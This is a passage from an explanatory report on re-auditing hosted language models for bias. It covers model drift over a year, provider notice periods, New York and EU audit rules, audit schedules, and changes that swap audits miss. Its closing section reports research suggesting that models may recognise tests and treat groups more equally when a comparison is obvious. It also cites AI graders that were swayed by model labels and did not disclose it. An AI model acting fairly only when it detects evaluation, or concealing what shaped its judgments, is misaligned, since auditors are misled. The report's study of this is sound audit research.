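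In September 2025 Facchini tested four models. A year later only one, GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under its dated identifier, and Facchini tested it again alongside five newer models. Five weeks after that, six models judged the original pitch and five new pitches for start-ups in fields such as bookkeeping and physiotherapy. The three rounds used 248,400 calls in total.

Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

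d = (average for group 1 − average for group 2) / standard deviation.

In 2025 GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more than other founders, on an average investment of about 121,000 euros. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so the gap was 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47). If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from an elite university would receive more than a randomly chosen other founder 63% of the time.

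This premium was the largest effect in the study, but a degree is not a protected trait, and a fund may have good reasons to consider it. Facchini does not call the premium unfair. The premium serves as a test property because it is large enough to track and appears in every model. How long a finding about universities lasts is only indirect evidence of how long one about race or gender would.

### GPT-4.1 a year later

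The table shows d for GPT-4.1 on each date. A positive value means that the first group received more.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university vs other | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman vs man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French vs White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese vs White American name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish vs White American name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
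| Latinx vs White American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma vs White American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese vs American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British vs American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini first tested together all nine changes over the year. If the model had not changed, differences this large would arise by chance about once in 200 audits (p = 0.005). The prompts from the two years match byte for byte, so a change in wording can't have caused the differences.

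It is much harder to say which effects changed. Like the change for French names, the fall in the elite premium and the changes for Chinese and British universities were significant when Facchini treated every answer as independent, but not after clustering by name and correcting for nine tests. With clustering, the p-value for the fall in the elite premium was 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it. Clustering is a strict standard for this effect because every name appeared with every university.

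The joint result also deserves some caution because its p-value comes from a standard formula, which tends to give values that are too low when it tests many effects on few clusters. For the single effects, Facchini used a bootstrap suited to a small number of names. Facchini does not report the same joint test on the two rounds five weeks apart, which would have been a useful check.

In an exploratory breakdown, almost all of the fall in the elite premium came from Harvard's advantage over Utah, which dropped from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. Oxford's advantage over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin each changed by less than 500 euros. An auditor who had used only British universities would have concluded that the premium was stable.

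Even if the change is real, its cause is unknown. OpenAI may have altered how it runs the model or put a different model behind the same identifier. In 2025 Facchini's software did not store the model string returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Only the saved code shows which model Facchini requested. Facchini therefore claims only that the answers returned under this identifier changed. Such a change is enough to make the old audit out of date for a firm that relies on it.

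The origin results are the weakest part. GPT-4o generated the names, and nobody checked whether people or models associate them with the intended groups. Each group has only three names per gender, so leaving out one name could reverse the sign of the smaller effects.

### Ordinary movement over five weeks

To see how much models change in a few weeks, Facchini repeated the original test on five models whose identifiers had stayed the same. The p-values in the table come from the strict test, which clusters by name and corrects for nine comparisons.

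| Model | Elite premium (d), September 2026 | Elite premium (d), October 2026 | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.009 |

Facchini points out that GPT-4.1's elite premium changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. That ratio is unreliable because the five-week change was only 0.01. With 5,400 answers per test, sampling error alone would commonly make two tests of an unchanged model differ by about 0.04, so a change as small as 0.01 is partly luck. The contrast is also weaker when other models are included. The root-mean-square change of the five models over five weeks was 0.12, slightly more than GPT-4.1's change over the year.

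Claude Fable 5.1 showed the clearest change. Its premium almost doubled, from about 37,000 to about 71,000 euros. d rose by a smaller proportion because the amounts also became more spread out, which increased its denominator. The share of answers offering exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Facchini used the same code and settings on both dates, and Anthropic returned the same model string.

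In October, the first fifth of Claude's answers took 48 minutes and the remaining four-fifths took 18, so Anthropic may have served the two parts differently, which could explain Claude's change. But Facchini repeated the audit of each model only once and cannot tell whether the change was lasting or part of Claude's normal variation.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks unstable rather than changed. Its premium halved between the two dates, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September test. Most of its answers fall on a few round amounts, so the average can move a long way when a few answers shift from one amount to another. An auditor should spread each audit over several days and send the prompts in random order, because a single afternoon may not be typical. Facchini did neither and recommends a randomised order for future studies.

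### Where the premium went in the successors

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its provider's successor. Responses from OpenAI's two models were collected on the same day, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference between them. In the other three pairs, the new model's responses were collected a year after the old one's.

| Original and successor | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium as d |
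|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) → Mistral Large (December 2025) | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Mistral's premium shrank in euros, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts vary much less (the standard deviation fell from 106,000 to 39,000 euros). The reverse happened with OpenAI's pair. An auditor who reports d should therefore also give the difference in the original units, and anyone setting a legal or internal limit on unequal treatment should specify which measure it uses.

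In every pair, the nine effects taken together differed between the two models. After correction for all 36 individual comparisons, only two differences remained significant, both in DeepSeek. One was in the elite premium, and the other was in the advantage for women, which rose from 0.19 to 0.54.

DeepSeek's elite premium also shifted from the amount invested toward the decision to fund. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, and gave funded elite founders 30,435 euros more than other funded founders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro funded about 91% and 57%, but the difference in amounts fell to 9,403 euros. An auditor who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the premium had fallen by two-thirds, although it had more than doubled across all founders when rejected founders were counted as receiving zero.

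The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose a firm audits the salaries that a model recommends for successful candidates. If a new version rejects more women but recommends equal pay for those it accepts, the audit will show a smaller pay gap even though the model treats women worse. A repeated audit should include everyone who enters the process and record both the decision and the amount.

### Why the finding can last longer than the audit

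Facchini uses these results to build a theory of when audits expire, called evidence anchoring. In this theory, expiry depends on whether a bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a bias comes from training data that most developers share, it should persist when a provider replaces the model. But the audit's figures describe one model on one date, so they stop being accurate when the provider changes that model, even though the bias is still there. The firm that must answer for the system can't tell when this happens, because only the provider knows about the change.

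The elite premium fits this account. It was positive in all 16 tests on the original pitch. When six models judged six pitches each, it was significant in 33 of the 36 model-pitch combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But its size depended heavily on the pitch. Mistral's largest premium, for example, was 2.7 times its smallest.

Facchini formed most of the theory after seeing the data from September 2025 and September 2026, so those results are not an independent test of it. Only the prediction that the premium would appear with every pitch came before the data it concerned. The study also covers only one of the four situations the theory describes, a shared bias in a model that someone else controls.

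An auditor cannot safely assume that a bias involving a protected trait persists across a class of models. Women had an advantage in all 16 tests, but race gaps in hiring reversed between model generations in the study by Gao and colleagues. Facchini suggests that regulators could audit a whole class of models, since the result would still hold after a change of model. That works only for biases common to the class, and the auditor has to keep testing new models to find out which biases those are.

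### A two-day check on consumer complaints

A much shorter check found no drift. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied how models decide complaints against banks. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote real complaints from a public American database in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and places. The main decision model, GPT-4o-mini, then assigned each version to one of three tiers: no action (0), a correction without payment (1), or payment (2).

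Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or wealthier writers did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. Individual results were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time. Some of the rewrites had changed the facts. One checking model flagged a material change in 3.3% of them and another in 11.7%, but removing the rewrites that either model flagged hardly reduced the instability.

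Priest then tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision, a remedy that a customer can apply without access to the model's weights. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap between college and high-school styles fell from 0.031 tiers to 0.002. In a second system, which gives probabilities for the three tiers, the same step reversed the gaps for age and education.

The original decisions were made on 19 October 2026 and those on the plain versions on 21 October, so a change in the model between the two dates could have caused the improvement. To test this, Priest had GPT-4o-mini decide all 36 versions of 100 complaints again on a single day. The new decisions matched those from 19 October in 97.2% of cases, and the average tier did not change.

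The high rate of matching answers is good evidence that the model's decisions were broadly the same two days later, but weaker evidence that the gap stayed the same. If all the changed decisions had moved up one tier for college styles and down one for high-school styles, the gap would have shifted by about 0.056 tiers, which is nearly twice the original gap. The match rate can't rule that out, so an auditor has to compare the gaps directly.

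When Priest did so, the result was too imprecise to be useful. On the 100 complaints, the plain style reduced the education gap by 0.004 tiers, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.032. That range includes both no effect and the 0.029 reduction found earlier with 500 complaints. The small sample is the likely reason, because the original decisions on the same 100 complaints were just as inconclusive. Stable results on two days do not conflict with Facchini's finding of change over a year.

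### How much warning providers give

Facchini examined the public documentation and terms of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models, to learn whether firms can expect notice of a change. One person classified the 43 relevant passages with help from a language model, and no second reader confirmed the classification. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms.

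| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for GPT-4.1, due to shut down in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for Mistral Large (November 2024) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 was still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | It withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026 |
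| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. They let customers leave and let the company change or discontinue its service.

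These notice periods apply to retirement, but a provider can also redirect an old name to a new model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and began redirecting its identifier to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. Google disclosed the redirect in a changelog, but according to Facchini, the model's response does not reveal it. Within weeks, a September audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore no longer described the model behind that name, although a customer's software would have kept working as before.

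Changes in how a provider runs the same model are the hardest to trace. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but it gives no dates. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will keep the same model, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did date one such change, the new safety filter it added when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights on 1 July 2026. Facchini found no document explaining the changes in GPT-4.1 or Claude Fable 5.1.

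### New York's yearly audit

New York City was early to set a legal interval for auditing hiring software. Its Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that substantially help employers choose candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may rely on an audit for one year from its date. The employer is responsible for having the audit done, even when it bought the tool from someone else.

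This schedule does not depend on whether the model changes. An employer could commission an audit in January, receive a different model from the provider in February and still rely on the January result until the following year. The guidance does not specify whether replacing the model inside a tool makes it a new tool that needs its own audit before use.

The required test also differs from an identity-swap audit because it normally compares the success rates of real applicants. The auditor calculates the rate for each sex and racial group, then divides it by the rate of the most successful group. Like the comparisons of loan applicants described earlier, this cannot show whether the tool treats similar applicants the same way. An auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Employers can still run an identity-swap audit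 in addition to the required test.

Historical data can also mix results from several models. Suppose a tool treated two equally qualified groups alike for nine months, and then the provider replaced the model with one that produced a gap of 8 percentage points between them. If applications arrived evenly, a yearly audit would find a gap of 2 points. Splitting the data at each known change of model would reveal the larger gap, but the law does not require this.

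DCWP says the law does not require an employer to act on the result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

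DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement would make more employers carry out the yearly audit, but a January audit could still be out of date by December.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, but sets no fixed interval for doing so. The data must let them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that offers the finished system, such as a recruitment tool, and it may depend on another company's language model.

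Most of the high-risk rules for hiring do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for systems used in employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The monitoring duty for hiring tools will probably start then too. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some systems linked to regulated products.

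The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes some monitoring easier. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems were permitted to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to firms that use AI systems. An identity-swap audit with invented names rarely needs such data, but a check on how real applicants fared may need it.

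Facchini notes that the Act requires a recruitment company to monitor its tool for as long as people use it, but does not appear to set a notice period for changes to the underlying language model. The company has to discover those changes itself or negotiate a contract that obliges the model's provider to announce them.

### When to repeat the audit

The law may set a minimum interval, but a firm must still decide how often to test. It can audit at fixed intervals, audit whenever a provider announces a change, or run small checks continuously. These options differ in how many calls they need and how long a harmful change can go unnoticed.

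With a fixed interval T, a change that can happen at any time goes untested for T/2 on average. The next audit may also miss it. If each audit has a probability q of detecting the change, then

average delay = T(1/q − 1/2).

If a yearly audit has an 80% chance of detecting a change, the average delay before detection is nine months. Auditing every quarter cuts the delay to a little over two months but takes four times as many calls.

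An audit triggered by an announcement can finish before the firm switches models. OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, which is plenty of time to run the old and new models side by side. Facchini recommends auditing again whenever there is a retirement notice, redirect or changed model string. But this rule would not have prompted an audit of the changes in GPT-4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which nobody announced.

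Small, frequent checks can catch unannounced changes because noticing that a model's answers have changed takes far fewer calls than measuring a change in the gap between identities. Facchini needed 5,400 calls per test for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the elite premium, even with every answer treated as independent. About 650 calls on each date would have given the same chance of detecting the 4.7% fall in GPT-4.1's average investment over the year. For the jump in Claude's answers of 420,000 euros, about 40 calls on each date would have been enough.

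A firm could therefore send the same 100 prompts every week and compare the answers with a large stored sample. It should choose the measure in advance, such as the share of yes answers or the average score. With a threshold of p = 0.01, the weekly test would raise a false alarm about once every two years. A change like Claude's would almost certainly show in the first week. A shift in the average like GPT-4.1's would raise an alarm in about 15% of weeks, so the firm would take six or seven weeks on average to detect it.

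The weekly check can only indicate that a full audit is due, not whether the model has become less fair. It can also miss a change that helps one group as much as it hurts another, since the overall average would stay the same.

The table compares the schedules for a firm that follows the alarm rule described earlier. Under that rule, a full audit takes 10,000 calls, for 2,500 pairs and 2,500 placebo pairs. The figures assume one announced model change a year, for which the firm audits both the old and new models. They don't include confirming and investigating a real alarm. The delays are the average time until the next test and don't account for missed detections.

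| Schedule | Calls per year | Wait after an announced change | Wait after an unannounced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 10,000 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Quarterly audit | 40,000 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Audit at each announced change | 20,000 | none | until the next announced change |
| Weekly check, with a full audit after an alarm | about 10,000 | days | days for a large shift, weeks for a small one |
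| Announced changes and weekly checks | about 30,000 | none | days for a large shift, weeks for a small one |

The last schedule is the best choice for most firms that use a hosted model. It takes fewer calls than a quarterly audit and usually finds a problem sooner. A firm should add a full audit whenever twelve months have passed without one, in case a gap has changed while the overall answers stayed the same. A hospital or a large employer may want quarterly audits as well, because a model that makes thousands of decisions a day can harm many people in six weeks.

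The firm also needs a plan for when an audit confirms an alarm. It cannot restore the earlier version of a hosted model, and the standard contracts give it no right to demand that version. If the firm kept a second model ready, already audited on the same pairs and prompts, it could switch at once. Otherwise, it would have to keep using a model it knows has changed or hand the decisions back to people.

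## Changes that an identity-swap audit can miss

A repeated audit detects a change in a model only if the change alters the gap or the flip rate for the cases and groups the auditor chose. Besides equal treatment, a firm relies on the model's standard for a good applicant, its ability to recognise one, and the way it describes people. These can all change while the gap stays at zero.

### Flips that cancel out

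Suppose a firm tests 1,000 pairs before and after an update. Before the update, 20 discordant pairs favour Greg Baker and 20 favour Jamal Jones. Afterwards, 90 favour each. The gap is zero both times, but the flip rate has risen from 4% to 18%.

If the placebo flip rate has risen just as much, the model has become less stable in general. If it hasn't, the model may have developed opposite preferences for different kinds of job. Suppose half the applications are for sales jobs and half for warehouse jobs. After the update, 80 discordant pairs in sales favour Baker and 10 favour Jones, and the counts are reversed for warehouse jobs. Each half has a gap of 14 percentage points, but in opposite directions. An auditor can find this by calculating the gap separately for each kind of job, using categories chosen in advance.

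Averages can hide this kind of cancellation in other measures. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared the personality differences that models attribute to men and women with those found in people. One model's overall difference in Japanese, 0.54 standard deviations, was close to the human figure of 0.47, but only because errors on narrower traits cancelled out.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a vanishing gap alongside a rising flip rate in a simulated hiring process. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés under names from eight groups defined by race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that explained how the applicant suited the job. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then judged 5,000 sets of eight matched versions under two other prompts, scoring each applicant's fit from 1 to 10.

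If k of the eight versions reach the pass mark, k(8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs contain one pass and one failure. A single failure therefore gives that set a flip rate of 7/28, or 25%. The table shows the averages for a pass mark of 6, using summaries that Gemma wrote.

| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
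| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Scores based on the résumé differed significantly between groups. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group differences disappeared but flips became more common. An auditor who tracked only the group differences would have reported an improvement.

Much of this instability probably has little to do with identity. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the tone of the fourth sentence unusually strongly, rerunning the model with the same name and a different random seed also changed it unusually strongly. The flip rates in the table include this noise. A firm could rerun each application under the same name, which takes little compute and would identify about three-quarters of the most fragile cases for a person to review.

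### A new standard for everyone

Suppose that an update cuts the approval rate from 60% to 30% under both names. Out of 1,000 pairs, the number approved under both names falls from 580 to 280. If 20 pairs are still approved only under the first name and 20 only under the second, the gap remains zero and the flip rate remains 4%, even though the model now approves half as many people.

Two models that pass the same swap test can have very different standards. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only whether the surname was common or typical of Chile's elite. For both Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, an equivalence test ruled out a surname effect as large as 0.10 standard deviations. Yet Gemini's scores differed from those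 of a fixed scoring rule by 1.4 points on average, and DeepSeek's by 58. DeepSeek ranked the candidates almost exactly as the rule did, but apparently used a much narrower range of scores. A firm that switched from one model to the other and kept its old pass mark could see a drastic change in how many candidates it approved, with no change in the gap between surname groups.

A new standard can also harm one group more than another. For example, a model might approve 60% of men and 60% of women until an update makes it reject anyone with a career break. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men have had a break, and breaks are unrelated to their other qualifications, approvals fall to 42% for women and 54% for men. The swap audit still finds no gap, because both versions of each résumé show the same career history. Comparing approval rates among real applicants, as New York requires, would reveal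 the 12-point difference. The auditor could then confirm the cause by testing résumés that differ only in whether they include a break.

A model can also penalise applicants for having any name at all. In Abdullah X's study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates with elite, common and rare surnames 2.7 to 5.8 points lower than the same candidates without names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found a similar penalty in a version of Gemini, which marked down an underqualified applicant under names from all six groups tested. A version of Claude instead marked up a strong applicant under every kind of name. If such a penalty appeared after an update, a comparison of two names would miss it, so the auditor should include a nameless version of each case.

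### Neutral because it cannot judge

A model whose scores depend little on a résumé's substance may also be little affected by the name on it. Webster tested whether models responded to substance by submitting three nameless résumés, including for jobs they did not match. For a human resources manager job, a version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 out of 100, a call-centre team manager's 61 and a finance manager's 24. A version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89.

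Webster also sent the models two résumés from a waiter and barista applying to be a finance director. One was well written and the other was full of financial terms used nonsensically. Grok's ratings depended almost entirely on whether the résumé contained these terms, while ChatGPT and Gemini rated both résumés very low. Webster argues that Grok's apparent lack of bias in the name test was an "Illusion of Neutrality" that arose because it failed to evaluate candidates.

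This explanation is plausible but depends heavily on one model and a few résumés. Grok had some ability to detect quality, because all 13 versions Webster tested, including Grok, rated the three original résumés differently when each was sent for its intended job. A model that judges merit poorly can also still be biased. The result does show that an auditor needs evidence of a model's competence before treating a zero gap as a sign of fairness. If an update turned a capable model with a three-point gap into one that only matched keywords, the gap could fall to zero and look like progress.

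The check described for fine-tuned models, which uses plainly strong and plainly weak applications, might not catch this, because strong applications usually contain the right keywords. The auditor should add strong applications written for a different job and weak ones full of relevant terms.

### Groups, outcomes and wording outside the test

A swap audit can detect unequal treatment only of the groups it includes, so tests of race and gender alone would have missed the penalty for disabled candidates. Some signs of identity are specific to a country. When Abdullah X asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate people's social status from Chilean surnames, the model put the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. A standard list of American names would not include these surnames, so an audit that used it would miss this difference.

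Testing groups separately can hide what happens to people who belong to two of them. If a model approves 55% of White men, 45% of White women, 45% of Black men and 55% of Black women, the average is 50% for each race and each gender, so the race and gender gaps are both zero. Yet Black men do 10 points worse than White men, and Black women do 10 points better than White women. Webster found that another version of Gemini marked down only Black men for the human resources job. The auditor should therefore report every combination that has enough pairs.

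Unequal treatment can also appear in an outcome that the audit did not record. For example, the elite premium that Facchini measured moved from the size of an investment to the decision to fund. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025) found negligible differences between personas when models answered exam questions, but pronounced differences when models gave salary negotiation advice. *AgentFairBench* (2026) adds that a test of single decisions cannot show differences in what information an AI agent requests. An agent might approve two applicants equally often but ask one of them for more documents.

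Changes in wording are harder to monitor because averages may barely move. In Nghiem and colleagues' summaries, average length differed between groups by less than one word, and average tone by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger differences were in extreme cases. For example, Llama described a candidate for chief executive as able to direct staff when the name suggested an Asian woman, but listed staff management and fiscal accountability when it suggested a Black man. A program that measures how much initiative a text attributes to someone scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90, although many readers would probably see a smaller difference.

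An auditor can count how many pairs differ by more than some large amount and compare that with the count from reruns under the same name. If another model grades the text, the auditor should hide every label that might influence it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had AI agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models, and mostly didn't disclose that the labels had influenced them.

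### Equal approvals and unequal activations

In the examples so far, a better set of outputs would reveal the change. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) argues that outputs are not enough. The study gave Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans.

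Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. In the 22 discordant pairs, it favoured the White name 12 times and the Black name 10 times (p = 0.83). The standard error formula used earlier gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence of near-equal treatment under this prompt.

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked at Gemma's activations, its internal representation of the text. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token, where the model produces its decision, and calculated

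μ = average of (activation with the Black name − activation with the White name).

The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the activation v while the model read an application:

v′ = v + αμ.

A positive α pushes the activation towards the activations for Black names, and a negative α towards those for White names. The strengths tested went up to 40. Among 32 approved applications with White names, the strongest positive push in some middle layers turned almost every approval into a refusal. Pushing in the other direction, or starting from refusals, had little effect.

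An α of 1 adds the average difference a name change makes to the activations, and in the earlier audit, changing the name altered the decision in only 1.5% of pairs. Tripathy and Buckmann put μ at about 1% of the size of the activations, so an α of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation. The experiment shows that the model's decisions can respond to this direction, but no ordinary name change would shift the activations nearly that far.

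They also took μ from one of the last layers and added it in a middle layer, where a strength of α = 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the model amplifies racial information that remains relevant to its decisions. But μ is much longer in the late layers, so the same α adds a larger vector, which could explain at least part of the result.

As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated μ for pairs of names from the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions. This supports the claim that Gemma represents race and not just individual names. It is weaker evidence that race has a special effect on decisions, because a shorter vector gives a weaker push at the same α. A placebo vector should be as long as the original, just as a placebo edit should be as large as the original edit, but they report none of equal length. The opposite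 push had a weak effect, which suggests that direction matters as well as length. Testing many random vectors of the same length as the original would be a better control.

The other two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also approved the two groups at similar rates, and their internal differences also grew from layer to layer. But in Qwen, the push worked best on applications with Black names and in later layers. In Llama, it disrupted the model so much that neither permitted answer was likely, so the test was uninformative. Because Gemma and Qwen had opposite asymmetries, the results don't support a general claim that models hide a prejudice against Black applicants. An auditor would have to repeat the internal test for every new model.

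Tripathy and Buckmann also report that a very small fine-tune designed to produce bias removed Gemma's equal treatment. That doesn't show that benign fine-tuning would do the same, because their training directly rewarded unequal approvals, a reward that ordinary task data don't contain. The benign fine-tuning described earlier moved fairness scores in both directions. Tripathy and Buckmann also did not test whether Gemma would learn an arbitrary preference just as easily, such as one for names with certain initials. If it would, the ease of the training would not be evidence of a hidden racial bias.

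In a further test, an automated search produced system prompts that caused gaps of between 2 and 28 percentage points. None of the prompts mentioned race, but the two with the largest gaps included an instruction to consider the applicant's name. An ordinary swap audit under those prompts would have found the gaps.

### What internal measurements can add

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. They suggest that regulators could require developers to show that adding vectors like μ does not systematically change decisions. The main objection is that a model's activations affect people only through its decisions. If two applicants receive the same mortgage on the same terms, a difference in activations has not yet harmed either of them.

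There is also evidence that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions. The eight models Abdullah X tested mostly associated elite surnames strongly with high status, but their decisions barely changed. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.20. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, but the results for single models are more persuasive. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, yet its decision scores differed by only 0.01 points. Abdullah X measured the associations by asking the models, not by examining their activations.

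Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined Mistral-7B's activations as it predicted how different groups of Americans would answer survey questions. In parts of the model, the distances between the groups' representations resembled their real differences in opinion. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their average error. An auditor may therefore be able to read a person's identity from the activations even when that identity hardly affects the answer.

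Other internal measures are more closely tied to decisions. Fuentes and Mueller found a direction in small models that tracks how expert a person seems. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along it raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. If an update made the model's estimate of expertise depend more on race, a later change in the prompt or the hiring threshold could plausibly turn that dependence into unequal decisions. Some software uses a model's internal representations without generating text, a case that *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) discusses. Embedding models that rank résumés work this way, and their internal representation is the output.

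For repeated audits, the most useful internal method may be one that compares a model with its earlier version. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe each sentence by how similar its activation is to those of 1,000 neutral sentences. This gives both versions a common scale, even if fine-tuning has rearranged their activations. The researchers then measure how much closer sentences about a group are to positive statements than to negative ones, and call the result B. The change is

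ΔB = B after fine-tuning − B before fine-tuning.

A negative ΔB means that the group has moved towards the negative statements. ΔB correlated with changes in harmful, stereotyped or toxic text in 15 of 18 settings. Its AUC for identifying models whose bias had increased ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test takes about three minutes.

Jeliński and colleagues got these results from models they had fine-tuned on harmful text to varying degrees. The measure was less reliable with LoRA, which many firms use, and with the smallest model. They did not test it against decisions about matched applicants. They present it as a complement to output tests, and a firm could reasonably treat a large ΔB as a reason to run a full swap audit.

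None of these methods has an agreed threshold for an unacceptable result. With Tripathy and Buckmann's method, a large enough α might make almost any model fail. An auditor could instead record the smallest α that reverses half of the approvals and compare it with the values for the previous version and for random directions of the same length. A fall from 25 to 5 between versions would justify testing more prompts but would not show that the model had become unfair.

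Tripathy and Buckmann are right that equal outputs under one prompt do not guarantee equal treatment under another prompt or after an update, but no internal test can guarantee that yet either. Outputs should count for more than internal tests when deciding whether a model is treating people equally now, and most customers of hosted models can see only the outputs.

### Whether models recognise the test

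An output audit could also mislead if a model treats people more equally when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of the six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's activations, with an AUC above 0.7. This does not show that the models behaved differently on the test prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses this distinction and cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when it mentions being tested.

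The most suggestive evidence about identity comes from *FairFund-Bench*, in which Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When Lukk disguised the comparison by also varying the people's circumstances, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the race comparisons and 28% of the gender comparisons. The average gap rose from $36 to $121 for race and from $25 to $102 for gender.

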